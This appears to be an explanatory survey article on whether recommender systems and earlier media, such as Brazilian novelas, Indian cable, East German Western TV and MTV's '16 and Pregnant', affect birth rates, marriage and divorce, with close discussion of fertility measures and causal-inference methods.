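# Can recommender systems change birth rates and family formation?

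## Births, media and recommender systems: the background

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting what that user will watch, click or reply to. Social media feeds, video sites and dating apps all use such systems. The question of whether they can change how many children people have, or whether people marry and stay married, is new. But economists have long tried to estimate how television, broadband and smartphones affected births, marriage and divorce, and most analysis of ranked feeds has to start from that work.

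Births have fallen in most rich countries at about the same time, which is why the question comes up now. In the United States, the general fertility rate, the number of births in a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44, fell 22% between 2007 and 2024, to 53.8 (Martin, Hamilton and Osterman 2025, *Births in the United States, 2024*). The provisional rate for 2025 is 53.1 (Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory 2026, *Births*). *Wide and Shallow* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo 2026) tracks the total fertility rate in the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. This rate is the number of children a woman would have if, at each age, she had children at that year's rate for women of that age. The median fell from 1.71 in 2007 to 1.44 in 2023, when 37 of the 38 countries were below 2.1, roughly the level at which a generation replaces itself.

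The first iPhone went on sale in June 2007, the year the Great Recession began. Many researchers expected births to recover along with the economy, but that did not happen. In *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, Myers and Hooper (June 2026) argued that the iPhone caused part of the American decline. Horsley (June 2026) covered the argument for NPR, the US public radio network, in *Can smartphones help explain the drop in birth rates?* However, evidence about smartphones applies only partly to recommender systems.

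If media changed birth rates by even 2% or 3%, the effect would rival that of a very expensive policy. Kearney and Levine (2026), in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, cite a review of two dozen articles on government payments to parents. The review suggests that raising a household's budget by 10%, or about $8,500 for a US household on the median income, lifts birth rates by between 0.5% and 4.1%. This would raise the US total fertility rate by at most 0.07 children per woman.

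### How births are counted

The general fertility rate is easy to compute, but it changes with the mix of ages between 15 and 44, even if birth rates at each age stay the same. The total fertility rate avoids this problem. Statisticians add up the birth rates of each five-year age group and multiply by five, because a woman spends five years in each group. In 2024, the US rates per 1,000 women were 0.2, 12.6, 55.8, 89.5, 93.7, 54.3, 12.7 and 1.1 for the age groups from 10–14 to 45–49. They add up to 319.9, and five times that is 1,599.5 births per 1,000 women, or 1.60 per woman. This matches the official figure in *Births*, the final statistics for that year by Osterman, Hamilton and colleagues. The same calculation with the provisional rates for 2025 gives 1.57.

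The total fertility rate combines the birth rates of women of different ages in a single year, so it is sensitive to when people have children. Suppose that every woman in a country has two children, one at 25 and one at 28. The total fertility rate is 2.0 every year. Now suppose that women born in 2000 or later have their two children at 27 and 30 instead. Nobody has a first child in 2025 or 2026, because the women born in 1999 had theirs in 2024 and the women born in 2000 will have theirs in 2027. Only second births remain, so the rate drops to 1.0. It returns to 2.0 in 2027, drops to 1.0 again in 2028 and 2029 because nobody has a second child in those years, and stays at 2.0 from 2030. Every woman still has two children, so completed family size, the number of children a group of women has had by the end of their childbearing years, does not change, even though the 2025 rate alone would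 suggest that fertility had halved. Demographers call these temporary drops in the rate a timing (or "tempo") effect.

Real postponement is more gradual. The demographers John Bongaarts and Griffith Feeney published a standard correction for it in 1998. Separately for first births, second births and so on, it divides the observed rate by 1 − *r*, where *r* is the yearly rise in the average age at those births. If these ages all rise by a tenth of a year every year while women still have two children each, the total fertility rate will be 1.8 for as long as the rise lasts. The Austrian Academy of Sciences applies the correction to the Czech Republic, where the rate fell to 1.13 in 1999, and attributes most of the drop to postponement. In Spain, the corrected rate fell along with the observed rate for much of the decline, so women there were mostly having fewer children.

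The Vienna Institute of Demography's *Demographic divides* (2026) has recent figures for all three measures:

| | Total fertility rate, 2024 | Rate adjusted for timing, 2022 | Completed family size, women born in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.60 | 1.95 | 2.12 |
| European Union | 1.34 | 1.54 | 1.63 |

The columns refer to different years, so timing alone does not explain the gaps between them. Women born in 1984 were already about 23 when the iPhone appeared, so they are a poor guide to women who had one at school.

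We don't yet know how many children those younger women will have in total. A woman born in 1995 will not turn 44 until 2039. Researchers can compare how many children each generation has had by a given age, and Kearney and Levine find that each recent group of American women has fallen further behind the ones before it. The gaps are large enough that they doubt the younger women will catch up. Their earlier paper, *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, documents rising childlessness at every observed age and falling completed fertility across high-income countries.

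So the overall decline in births is probably more than a delay, but the effect of any particular medium could still be only a delay. A study that counts births for three or four years after a network arrives may record a drop among women who went on to have as many children as they otherwise would have.

### How a recommender system ranks

A large platform holds far more items than anyone could look at, so the software first cuts the pool down to some hundreds or thousands of candidates: posts from accounts the user follows, say, or videos that similar users finished. A statistical model trained on past behaviour then estimates, for each candidate, how likely this user is to react in various ways, such as watching to the end, replying, sharing or hiding the item. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has set and adds up the results:

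score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

Finally, it sorts the candidates by score, often with extra rules, such as not showing five posts in a row from one account. The user's next actions become training data for the model.

The choice of weights can change which videos a user sees. For example, a user might have a 0.20 probability of finishing a video of a couple with a newborn and a 0.05 probability of replying to it, compared with 0.30 and 0.01 for a travel video. If finishing has a weight of 1 and replying a weight of 5, the newborn video scores 0.45 and the travel video 0.35, so the newborn video ranks first. If the company lowers the weight on replies to 1, the scores become 0.25 and 0.31, and the travel video ranks first. This user, and perhaps millions of others, will then see fewer videos of babies, even though nobody at the company made a decision about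 babies.

On a dating app, the candidates are people, and the system has to predict how both users will react, since a match requires both to say yes.

No publicly known commercial system includes births or marriages in its ranking score. A practical reason is that a platform can record a click within seconds, while a birth may come years later and the platform usually has no record of it. If ranking affects births at all, the effect is most likely a by-product of optimizing for viewing time, replies or matches. We can infer little from this about the size or even the direction of any effect.

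### Routes from media to family life

Economists most often discuss media's influence on births in terms of role models and norms. Kearney and Levine argue that parenthood has become a lower priority relative to other adult aims, and cite a 2023 Pew Research Center poll in which 71% of Americans rated a career they enjoy as very or extremely important for a fulfilling life, while 26% said the same of having children. They treat media as one of several influences on this shift. They also cite evidence that workers whose colleagues have fewer children go on to have fewer themselves. If so, a programme's effect on some viewers could spread to people who never saw it. Adserà (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, extends the idea to personalised feeds, which carry advice on the "right" age for children and on what they cost. She presents this as a possibility and calls for research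 on whether such material changes what people want or what they do.

Media also carry information about contraception and conception. One would expect this information to affect mainly unintended pregnancies, and the research that Myers and Hooper review finds the post-2007 decline sharpest in unintended births and among younger women. Such information can also increase births. Adserà mentions that some couples use cycle-tracking apps to conceive.

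Digital media may also affect family formation by taking time away from socialising in person. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo calculate from the American Time Use Survey that in-person socialising fell from 40.6 to 31.8 minutes a day among people aged 15 and over between 2003 and 2024, while games and computer leisure rose from 17.6 to 34.0 minutes. These trends do not show that one change caused the other. Better evidence comes from a randomised experiment by Allcott and colleagues, cited by Myers and Hooper, in which people who gave up Facebook for four weeks spent more time with family and friends offline. The experiment did not measure marriages or births, so an effect on either remains an inference.

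Media can also change how people find partners. In survey data reproduced by Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 3.9% of heterosexual American couples who met between 1994 and 1998 met online, and by 2017 the share was 39%. This doesn't necessarily mean that more couples form, since apps may only replace introductions by friends. Adserà is mostly concerned with who meets whom, because matching systems may pair people with similar education even more than before.

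The last route is work. A home internet connection lets some parents earn money without leaving a small child, which could raise births. Adserà calls the net effect ambiguous, because the same technology lets employers make demands around the clock.

These routes do not all push births in the same direction, and their importance probably differs between countries. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo attribute 70% of the fall in children per American adult aged 25 to 44 to a smaller share of married people, and the rest to married people having fewer children. For Finland, by contrast, they cite evidence that about three quarters of the fall in first births since 2010 took place among people who already had a partner. Dating apps could plausibly matter a good deal for the American decline, but it is harder to see how they would explain much of the Finnish one.

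### Access, content and ranking

Much of the public argument about phones and births runs together three different effects.

An access effect is what changes because a medium is available at all, including the time it takes from other activities. Myers and Hooper estimate one by comparing counties inside and outside the mobile network that carried the first iPhones. A content effect is what changes because of what the medium shows. For example, researchers have linked the small families in Brazilian soap operas to lower fertility among viewers. A ranking effect is what changes because a recommender system shows some available items rather than others. If two groups of people had the same phone, app and library of videos, and only the order of the videos differed, any later difference in births between the groups would be a ranking effect.

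An estimate of how access to phones or apps affects births cannot stand in for an estimate of how ranking affects them. Suppose that phones lower births by 5% in some region purely because people spend their evenings on them instead of going out. Access then has a considerable effect, but changing the ranking would have none unless it also changed the number of hours people spent on their phones. Ranking can also matter when access appears to have no effect. Suppose an app shows half its users videos that make family life look attractive and the other half videos that make it look miserable, with equal and opposite effects on births. A comparison of places with and without the app would find no effect, even though the ranking had influenced every user.

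Content studies come closer to measuring the effect of recommender systems, but a soap opera reaches people differently from a feed. It shows the same story to its whole audience, including many people who would not have looked for it. A feed shows each person a different mixture and tends to show more family videos to people who already like them, some of whom would have had children anyway. Ranking also usually changes how much of a given kind of material someone sees, rather than whether they see any, so the effect of a whole television series is probably larger than the effect of moving some videos up or down a list.

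The effects of access and ranking can overlap, because both can take time away from other activities. The arrival of the phone did this, and so does a ranking that keeps people scrolling for longer. The extra scrolling still counts as a ranking effect, because people would have spent less time on the same items in a different order.

### How researchers estimate these effects

The cleanest test would assign a medium to some people at random and withhold it from others. Nobody can do that with a national television network, so economists look for natural experiments, in which something other than the researcher exposes some people and not others in a way that resembles chance. A made-up example shows how the main methods work. A mobile network reaches Flat County in 2010 but Hill County only after 2013.

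| General fertility rate | 2009 | 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat County (network from 2010) | 70 | 62 | −8 |
| Hill County (no network) | 68 | 65 | −3 |

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in an exposed place with the change in an unexposed place. Flat County, which had the network, lost 8 births per 1,000 women, while Hill County, which did not, lost 3. The estimated effect of the network is therefore −8 − (−3) = −5 births per 1,000 women. On this reasoning, Flat County would have ended at 67 without the network, so the network lowered births by about 7.5%.

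The estimate is right only if the two counties would have changed by the same amount without the network, an assumption called parallel trends. Flat County may have been more urban, with more young women going to college, and might have lost 6 births per 1,000 anyway. The true effect would then be −2. Researchers usually check whether the counties moved together in the years before the network came. They also run placebo tests, such as pretending that the network arrived in 2005 and checking that the method finds no effect. A comparison that passes these checks could still be wrong, because the counties may have begun to diverge in 2010 for an unrelated reason.

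Coverage is seldom all or nothing, and companies tend to build first where customers are young or well off, which is a problem if those customers' birth rates were already changing. Researchers can address this with an instrumental variable, which shifts exposure but is assumed to affect the outcome in no other way. In a modified version of the example, the network covers 80% of people in Flat County and 30% in Hill County by 2013, and the only reason for the gap is that hills make networks expensive to build. The birth rate fell by 5 more in Flat County, where coverage was 50 percentage points higher. Dividing −5 by 0.5 gives −10, the estimated effect of going from no coverage to full coverage. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo use the ruggedness of the terrain in this way across US counties.

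The weak point is the assumption "in no other way". If hilly counties depended on mining, and a change in mining jobs also affected births there, the estimate would include that effect too. Dividing by a coverage gap of one half would also double any difference in births that came from other causes.

Two further problems affect all of these methods. The first is spillover, in which people who were exposed influence people who were not. If women in Hill County follow the example of friends in Flat County, births fall in both places and the comparison understates the effect. The second is that the comparison cannot detect the effect of anything that reaches both counties equally. This was manageable for television masts and mobile networks because they took years to spread. But a company can change the ranking of a feed for a whole country in one day, which leaves no unexposed county to compare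 with, unless the company keeps a holdout group of users on an older or different version of the system.

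## The arrival of television: Brazil, India and other rollouts

The best-known evidence that television can lower births comes from Brazil. Its total fertility rate fell from 5.8 in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991, although the government never adopted a population policy and for a time even banned advertising for contraceptives. Over the same years, the share of households with a television set rose from 8% to 81%. In the evening, most Brazilians watched soap operas, or novelas, from a single network, Rede Globo, and the women in these novelas had very few children. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008), a working paper of the Inter-American Development Bank, estimated how much of the decline in births was due to Globo. The journal version (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) reached the same conclusions with slightly smaller estimates.

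### How Globo spread across Brazil

Globo went on air in 1965, a year after the military took power. The generals wanted a national network that would unite a very large country and let them control political news, so they subsidised credit for television sets and chose Globo as their partner. They also gave station licences to political allies. This practice continued after civilian rule returned, when President José Sarney's government gave many licences to companies linked to members of Congress, who then voted to extend his term from four years to five.

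The politics help researchers isolate television's effect, because a licence that rewards a congressman has no obvious connection with local birth rates. Still, the rollout was far from random. Globo, a commercial network, first reached the most developed parts of Brazil, where women already had fewer children. Areas with well-connected politicians may also have received other favours, such as clinics, which is one reason to control for the number of doctors and nurses in each area, as the 2008 paper does in its analysis of census averages.

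La Ferrara and colleagues used the location, range and starting year of each Globo antenna to work out when the signal reached each of 3,659 areas, most of them about the size of a municipality. The number of areas with the signal rose from four in 1970 to 1,300 by 1980 and 3,147 by 1991.

In the censuses of 1970, 1980 and 1991, women aged 15 to 49 in areas with Globo had given birth to an average of 0.29 fewer children than women in other areas in the same census year. Comparing each area with itself at earlier censuses reduced the difference to 0.024, so more than nine tenths of the original gap came from differences between the areas Globo chose to enter and the rest. Adjusting for changes in wealth, schooling, marriage, religion and medical staff gave a final estimate of 0.027 fewer children per woman.

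The effect of 0.024 children is only about 1% of the average of 2.67, but the total number of children a woman has had changes slowly. A woman of 45 who had six children before the signal arrived still counts as having six afterwards. Also, an average of only 41% of households had a television over the period. If nobody else watched, the effect on women in those households would be about 0.06 children (0.024 divided by 0.41).

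The second analysis avoids the first of these problems by looking at births year by year. It uses the ages of children living at home, from a 5% sample of the 1991 census, to estimate when each woman gave birth over the previous 12 years. For 96% of women under 25, this method gave the same number of children as the women reported. In an average year between 1980 and 1991, 10% of the women in the sample had a baby. The arrival of Globo lowered that chance by 0.6 percentage points, or 6% of the average, with a margin of error from about 0.3 to 0.9 points. Having two more years of schooling was associated with a fall of the same size.

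The 2012 article, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), gives a final estimate of a 0.5 percentage point fall, which is 5% of the average and equivalent to the effect of 1.6 years of schooling. The post also attributes about 7% of Brazil's total fertility decline to Globo. A rough calculation from the 2008 census estimates gives a lower share, around 4%. Coverage rose by 86 percentage points, which at 0.027 fewer children per woman covered comes to a fall of 0.023, while the average number of children fell by 0.62. By either estimate, most of the decline had other causes.

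### Who had fewer children

The effect differed a good deal by age. These are the estimates from the 2008 working paper:

| Age | Average chance of a birth in a year | Change with Globo (percentage points) | Change relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | 11.4% | −0.2 (not statistically significant) | −2% |
| 25–34 | 13.6% | −1.1 | −8% |
| 35–44 | 5.8% | −0.65 | −11% |

This pattern matches the fall in fertility across Brazil. Women in their early twenties had about one child on average in both 1970 and 1991, but the average among women aged 40 to 44 fell from 6.4 to 4.9. Brazilian women were starting families at much the same age and stopping sooner, often through sterilisation. Globo is therefore unlikely to have affected only the timing of births, because a woman who decides at 33 that four children are enough, and has no more, ends up with a smaller family.

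Globo also had more effect on women with little schooling. When La Ferrara and colleagues let the effect vary with the woman's education, they obtained, in percentage points:

change in the yearly chance of a birth = −1.33 + 0.17 × years of schooling

The estimated fall is 1.3 points for a woman who never went to school, about 0.65 for a woman with four years of schooling, and zero at around eight years. Beyond that, the formula gives an increase, but this may just be the result of fitting a straight line. The paper suggests that better-educated women already knew about other ways of living from reading and from their acquaintances, so television had less to add. If this is right, the 5% figure may not apply to rich countries today, where almost every woman has more than eight years of schooling and the average family is already small.

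### How well the result holds up

The Brazilian estimate depends on the assumption of parallel trends. In tests of that assumption, Globo's arrival was not significantly related to earlier levels of fertility or earlier changes in it. The placebo tests are less reassuring than the paper's description of them.

One of these tests compares fertility among areas that did not yet have Globo, to check whether it was already lower in those that would receive it by the next census. The difference is not statistically significant, but the test is so imprecise that it could easily miss an existing gap as large as the effect attributed to television. With the full set of adjustments, the estimate is −0.042 children per woman, larger than the main estimate of −0.027, and its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is 0.028.

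Another test looks at women aged 45 to 54, who should be too old for Globo to affect whether they had children. The estimate should therefore be clearly zero, but it is a fall of 0.16 percentage points, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only 0.8% of these women had a baby in a given year, so the fall is a fifth of the average. Television may have affected this group too, since some women in their late forties still have children.

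The test on migrants is more convincing. For women who had moved within the past ten years, the authors used Globo coverage in the place each woman had left, and found a fall of 0.53 points, close to the main estimate. A new hospital or factory where she now lived could not easily explain that result.

Since 2012, econometricians have also found a weakness in this type of study. When a television signal spreads in stages, the standard method compares areas just receiving it partly with areas that already have it. If television's effect builds up over time, births in the early areas are still falling because of television, and the method subtracts this fall from the estimated effect in the late areas. The Brazilian effect does seem to build up, since each further year of coverage was associated with 0.009 fewer children per woman. This flaw would therefore probably make the published estimate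 too small. La Ferrara and colleagues have made their data public, so researchers could check the estimate with newer methods.

### Television or its programmes?

Globo's arrival had both an access effect and a content effect. The 2008 paper acknowledges that its data cannot separate the two and calls its evidence on content "only suggestive".

The novelas' content was unusual. A content analysis of all 115 novelas that Globo showed at 7 p.m. and 8 p.m. between 1965 and 1999 found that 72% of leading female characters under 50 had no children and 21% had one. None had four or more, and only 27% were married. Nobody appears to have planned this as a message about birth control, and the novelas did not openly discuss family planning. Many of the writers opposed the dictatorship and wanted to show freer ways of living. Small families were also practical, because a typical plot follows four or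 five families, and giving each of them six children would create too many characters.

The researchers used babies' names to test whether viewers took anything from the stories. In a random sample of 366 areas, they checked whether the 20 most common names among children born around 1994 included the name of a main character from that year's novelas. This was true of 33% of the areas with Globo and 8.5% of those without. The second figure represents four of only 47 areas, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. It shows that people watched and that the stories influenced how they named their children. But choosing a fashionable name is easy, and the result doesn't show that the same parents would have fewer children because a character did.

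The study also compared Globo with its main rival, SBT, which started in 1980 and relied heavily on imported programmes, including Mexican and American soap operas. SBT had no statistically significant effect on births, though one might expect both networks to lower fertility if having television were all that mattered. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Brazilian soap operas shown to impact social behaviors* attributes the contrast to the networks' different content.

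The SBT result is weak evidence. In areas without Globo, SBT's estimated effect was −0.48 percentage points, close to Globo's −0.6. But very few of these areas had SBT, so the estimate is imprecise (standard error 0.38) and compatible with both no effect and an effect larger than Globo's. The estimate for the whole country is smaller, at −0.23 points, and more precise. However, about nine in ten of the area-level observations with SBT also had Globo, so this estimate mostly measures what happened when SBT was added to Globo. SBT also had a smaller audience, which would weaken its effect whatever programmes it showed.

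The 2012 article has better evidence. As quoted by Conversable Economist, it reports that births fell more in the years just after novelas about people rising in society, and that the effect in any given year was stronger among women close in age to that year's main female characters. Owning a television alone would not produce either pattern. These are also the Brazilian results most relevant to recommender systems, because the network stayed the same while the stories changed. However, they don't isolate the effect of the family sizes shown on screen, because almost every leading woman had one child or none, year after year, and there were no novelas about large, happy families for comparison.

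The novelas' content probably accounts for some of the effect, but we can't tell from the studies how much. Even if the content accounts for all of it, the 5% effect came from years of exposure to a single dominant network, whose typical novela drew 60 to 80 million viewers.

### Divorce

In *Television and Divorce*, Chong and La Ferrara used the same rollout to estimate that the arrival of Globo raised the share of women aged 15 to 49 who were divorced or separated by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, as the Inter-American Development Bank reports. The increase was comparable to the effect of six more months of schooling for women, who had 3.2 years on average, and was largest in small communities where many people could watch Globo. The divorce rate rose by 0.1 points on average when the leading female character of a novela was divorced or unmarried.

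The study of separation and divorce used less data than the one on fertility, and the effect is small. Part of the increase may also reflect a change in what women reported rather than in how many couples broke up. Brazil only legalised divorce in 1977, and many women whose marriages had ended may have been reluctant to tell a census taker. Novelas full of separated and unfaithful characters could have made it easier to admit to a separation that had already happened. Misreporting is much less of a problem for births, because it is hard to hide a child who lives in the house.

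### Cable television in rural India

The Indian evidence covers a much shorter period and far fewer places. In *The Power of TV* (2007; final version 2009), Jensen and Oster followed people through three annual rounds of a survey, from 2001 to 2003, while cable was spreading. The survey covered 2,700 households in 180 villages across five states and territories. Of these villages, 91 had cable throughout, 68 never had it, and 21 gained it during the survey. The estimates come from comparing changes in the answers of women in those 21 villages with changes among women whose access to cable stayed the same.

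"The Power of TV: Cable Television and Women's Status in India" found that women in villages that gained cable were less likely to be pregnant afterwards. They also became less accepting of wife-beating and less likely to prefer sons, and they reported more say over their own lives. Some of the changes were as large as the effect of five years of schooling.

In India, fertility fell mainly because the gaps between births grew longer. In Brazil, where the data follow births over more than a decade, women stopped having children earlier. The Indian data are not enough to determine whether cable reduced family size or only delayed some births.

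Jensen and Oster also had no information on which programmes people watched, so their study provides little evidence about content. Many of these places already had television before cable arrived. In villages without cable, about three in ten of the women surveyed had a set at home. Cable meant more channels for them and a reason for others to buy a set or visit a neighbour who had one.

The development researchers Vegard Iversen and Richard Palmer-Jones re-examined the study using the original data and code, first in *TV, female empowerment and demographic change in rural India* (2014) and later in a journal article, *All You Need is Cable TV?* (2018). They reproduced most of the published results but doubted Jensen and Oster's interpretation of them.

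Iversen and Palmer-Jones found that cable had little effect on the attitudes of women with no schooling, who made up 54% of the sample. It lowered the score on the index of tolerance for wife-beating by 0.32 among women with some schooling, but by only 0.06 among women with none. The results for autonomy were similar. This is the opposite of Brazil, where television had the most effect on the least educated. However, they did not report a separate pregnancy estimate for women without schooling, so we don't know whether the contrast extends to births.

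They also pointed out that the changes came within about a year of cable's arrival, and that some appeared among women who did not own a television. Those women may have watched at a neighbour's house or picked up new ideas from friends who watched. But the same pattern would appear if something else, which the survey did not record, had reached the village at about the same time.

A further objection is that 21 villages are too few to give the study enough statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that exists. Iversen and Palmer-Jones created thousands of artificial datasets resembling the Indian survey, each with a known effect built in, and counted how often the analysis detected it. The analysis usually missed effects of the size that Jensen and Oster reported.

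Low power makes a statistically significant result less reliable. Suppose cable truly lowers the chance of pregnancy by 2 percentage points, and the standard error is also 2 points. An estimated fall is then significant only if it is at least 3.9 points, nearly twice the true effect, which happens about one time in six. This applies to the pregnancy result as much as to the results on attitudes, so even if cable did reduce pregnancies, the published estimate may well overstate the reduction.

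Jensen and Oster rejected the criticism of their indexes. They replied that only one of 18 ways to construct the index of attitudes to wife-beating made the result lose statistical significance, and that almost any empirical finding would fail a standard that strict. Berk Özler, a World Bank economist who quoted the reply in Development Impact's *How scientific are scientific replications?*, agreed with them. He also objected that the 2014 report had tested 54 combinations of subgroups and outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, two or three of these would appear significant by chance.

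Jensen and Oster seem to have the stronger argument about the index. Özler's objection is also a reason to be cautious about the finding on women without schooling, although the 2018 article reports that finding from a simpler analysis. Jensen and Oster's working paper had already noted larger effects among educated women. Neither point changes the fact that the study covered too few villages. The Indian study offers some support for the idea that new channels can change when women have children, but it is much weaker evidence than the Brazilian study and should count for little in any estimate of the size of the effect.

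### Western channels in East Germany, and time in front of the set

East Germany before 1990 comes closer to a test of content alone. Viewers everywhere could watch the state's channels, and most could also pick up West German television, but the Western signal did not reach the area around Dresden or part of the north-east. People with and without the signal therefore both had television but differed in what they could watch. Peter Bönisch and Walter Hyll used this gap in reception as an instrumental variable in *Television Role Models and Fertility* and found that watching Western television, where small families and childless adults were common, lowered fertility.

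This fits the Brazilian evidence, although East Germany was a very different society, where women were well educated, most had jobs, and contraception was easy to obtain. But only two parts of the country lacked the signal. If people around Dresden had more children for some local reason, such as religion or housing, the difference would look like an effect of television. Western programmes may also have led people to watch more television, in which case some of the effect would come from the time spent watching rather than from what the programmes showed.

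In *Does Television Kill Your Sex Life?* (2018), Adrienne Lucas and Nicholas Wilson looked more directly at whether television takes time away from sex. In household surveys of nearly four million people in 80 countries, people with a television at home were about 6% less likely to have had sex in the past week. Wealth and knowledge of reproductive health did not appear to explain the difference. But the study compared owners with non-owners and was not a natural experiment, and households that buy a television probably differ from others in ways the surveys do not record.

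Even if television does reduce sex by that much, births would probably fall by less than 6%. Couples who use reliable contraception would have the same number of children, and many of those trying for a baby would still conceive, perhaps a month or two later. A drop in sex also does not explain the Brazilian results very well. It should have lowered births among women under 25 too, but La Ferrara and colleagues found little change in that group. Nor would it make the effect depend on the age of the leading character.

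## Single programmes and campaigns, including randomised trials

When Globo reached a Brazilian town, it brought both new stories and a new way to spend evenings, and researchers could not fully separate the effects of the two. Studies of a single programme or campaign come closer to isolating the effect of content, because most of the audience already has a television or radio and only the message changes. The best-known of these studies, on an American reality show, was not randomised, and economists have argued about it for years.

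### "16 and Pregnant"

In June 2009, the American cable channel MTV began showing *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series about pregnant teenagers. Two related shows, *Teen Mom* and *Teen Mom 2*, followed. Kearney and Levine's *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, published in 2015, estimates that the shows reduced teenage births by 4.3% over the next year and a half, about a quarter of the total fall in that period. An earlier draft put the reduction at 5.7%, or around a third of the fall (Medical Xpress, 2014). Some people had worried that the shows would glamorise teenage pregnancy.

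The show started everywhere in the country at once, so there were no unexposed places to compare. Kearney and Levine instead compared places where its audience was larger and smaller, across 205 television markets. The show's ratings would be a misleading measure of exposure, because high teenage pregnancy in a market might itself lead more teenagers to watch. So they used how much people aged 12 to 24 in each market had watched MTV in the year before the show began as an instrumental variable. This predicts the show's audience but cannot reflect interest in the show itself.

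They then checked whether teenage births fell more after the launch in markets with a larger predicted audience. The data cover 24 quarters from 2005 to 2010, six of them after the launch. The model adjusts for local unemployment and each market's racial and ethnic mix. Each additional rating point lowered teenage births by an estimated 2.4%, with a standard error of 0.9.

A rating point means that 1% of the age group is watching, so the total of 4.3% implies an average audience of only about 1.8% of people aged 12 to 24. The estimate can be right only if many more teenagers saw an episode at some point or heard about the show from friends. That is possible, but the effect is large for a programme with so few viewers on a typical night.

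Kearney and Levine also looked at Google searches and Twitter, and found signs of increased interest in contraception and abortion. Many tweets were some version of "watching 16 and Pregnant makes me want to take birth control", though they don't show that viewers went on to use it. The economists David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner re-examined this evidence in *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant* (2019) and found that the link with the show disappears or turns negative when the analysis includes periods without new episodes. The link also depends on giving more weight to periods with more tweets, at a time when Twitter was growing very fast. Kearney and Levine had already called this part of their work "secondary and suggestive" in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?* (2016).

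### The dispute over parallel trends

The more important dispute is about births. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2018), in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, reproduced the published estimates exactly but rejected the parallel-trends assumption behind them. Between 2005 and 2010, birth rates fell by an average of 1.9% a year among white teenagers, 2.9% among Black teenagers and 6.3% among Hispanic teenagers. These groups also lived in different places. Black women made up 7.6% of the female population in the quarter of markets with the least MTV viewing and 20.3% in the quarter with the most. Births might therefore have fallen faster where MTV was popular even without the show, especially as the Great Recession seems to have affected births differently in each group.

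Kearney and Levine adjusted for each market's racial and ethnic mix, but not for the possibility that births were falling at a different pace in each group. When Jaeger and colleagues let the trend in births depend on a market's racial and ethnic mix in 2005, the estimated effect shrank to about a third of its original size. When they also let the trend depend on unemployment in 2005, the estimate fell to about a tenth of the original. Neither of these smaller estimates is statistically significant.

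They also ran placebo tests, using pretend launch dates in 11 successive quarters from mid-2005 to early 2008. Every test produced an apparent fall in births, and nine of the falls were significant at the 10% level. With a pretend launch at the start of 2007, the estimated fall was 2.2% per rating point, almost the same as for the real show. The tests share most of their data, so they are not 11 independent failures, and none of the results stays significant after the strictest corrections for multiple testing. But even the smallest false effect is more than half the size of the real estimate.

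Kearney and Levine (2018), in *A Comment on Jaeger, Joyce, and Kaestner (2018)*, stood by their conclusion. They mainly objected that their critics overfitted the data. A trend based on a market's racial mix is closely correlated with its MTV viewing, so adding the trend leaves the model little information to detect even a real effect of the show. They also noted that earlier trends look parallel among white teenagers, for whom the estimated effect is significant and about as large as the overall one. That effect disappeared only when Jaeger and colleagues gave every market its own trend line, which leaves very little variation for estimating the effect over only six years.

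Kearney and Levine ran a placebo test with a pretend launch in early 2008 and found no significant effect. But the test is imprecise. Its estimate is −1.3 with a standard error of 1.7, so the result is compatible with a false effect as large as the −3.6 they estimated for the real show.

Kearney and Levine's argument about timing is harder to dismiss. Births in markets that watched more MTV were already falling relative to other markets before the show, but they also dropped suddenly when it began. In an earlier draft, Jaeger and colleagues fitted a quadratic trend for each market, which is one way to separate the sudden drop from the existing decline. The show's estimated effect remained significant, at a 1.6% fall per rating point. Most placebo tests using quadratic trends and pretend launch dates find no significant fall. However, two produce significant effects larger than the estimate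 for the real launch, with a fall of 1.9% for spring 2004 and a rise of 2.2% for late 2005. Because the method can produce effects this large for pretend launches, the estimated 1.6% fall is not very convincing.

Drawing on the dispute, Kahn-Lang and Lang (2018) argued in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences* that similar earlier trends are neither necessary nor sufficient for the parallel trends assumption to hold. For example, boys and girls grow at a similar pace until girls enter puberty, which they do earlier than boys. A researcher studying something that happened only to girls at about 13 would see a decade of nearly parallel growth followed by a sudden gap, and could easily attribute the gap to the wrong cause. Similarly, markets that had followed the same trend until 2009 could have diverged because the recession hit them differently.

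Two markets can also make a fair comparison even if their earlier trends differed. For example, if births diverged in 2003 because a factory closed in one market, and the effects had faded by 2006, the two could still be compared fairly in 2009. The failed placebo tests therefore count against the MTV estimate without refuting it. Kahn-Lang and Lang recommend asking why the markets differed initially, and whether the data can rule out a trend steep enough to explain the whole effect. They also point out that the choice of scale is an assumption. Because Kearney and Levine analysed percentage changes, they assumed that without the show, the birth rate would have fallen one and a half times as much in a market with 45 births per 1,000 teenagers as in a market with 30.

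The size of the estimate depends heavily on how one handles trends. In this table, the last column scales the published total in proportion:

| Adjustment for trends | Fall in teenage births per rating point | Implied total fall |
|---|---|---|
| None, as published | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| Curved trend for each market | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| Trends that vary with racial and ethnic mix | about 0.8% | about 1.4% |
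| Trends that vary with racial and ethnic mix and unemployment | about 0.2% | about 0.4% |

The lower rows probably deserve more weight, because births were falling at different rates in different groups. But Kearney and Levine are right that these adjustments make a true effect hard to detect. The show may have prevented some teenage births, but the 4.3% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many.

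### A radio campaign in Burkina Faso

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. *Mass Media and Contraception Use* (Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen, 2026) reports one from rural Burkina Faso, where the total fertility rate was 6.7 in 2010 and radio was the main mass medium. The researchers randomised both the message and access to radio, so they could estimate the effect of each in the same population.

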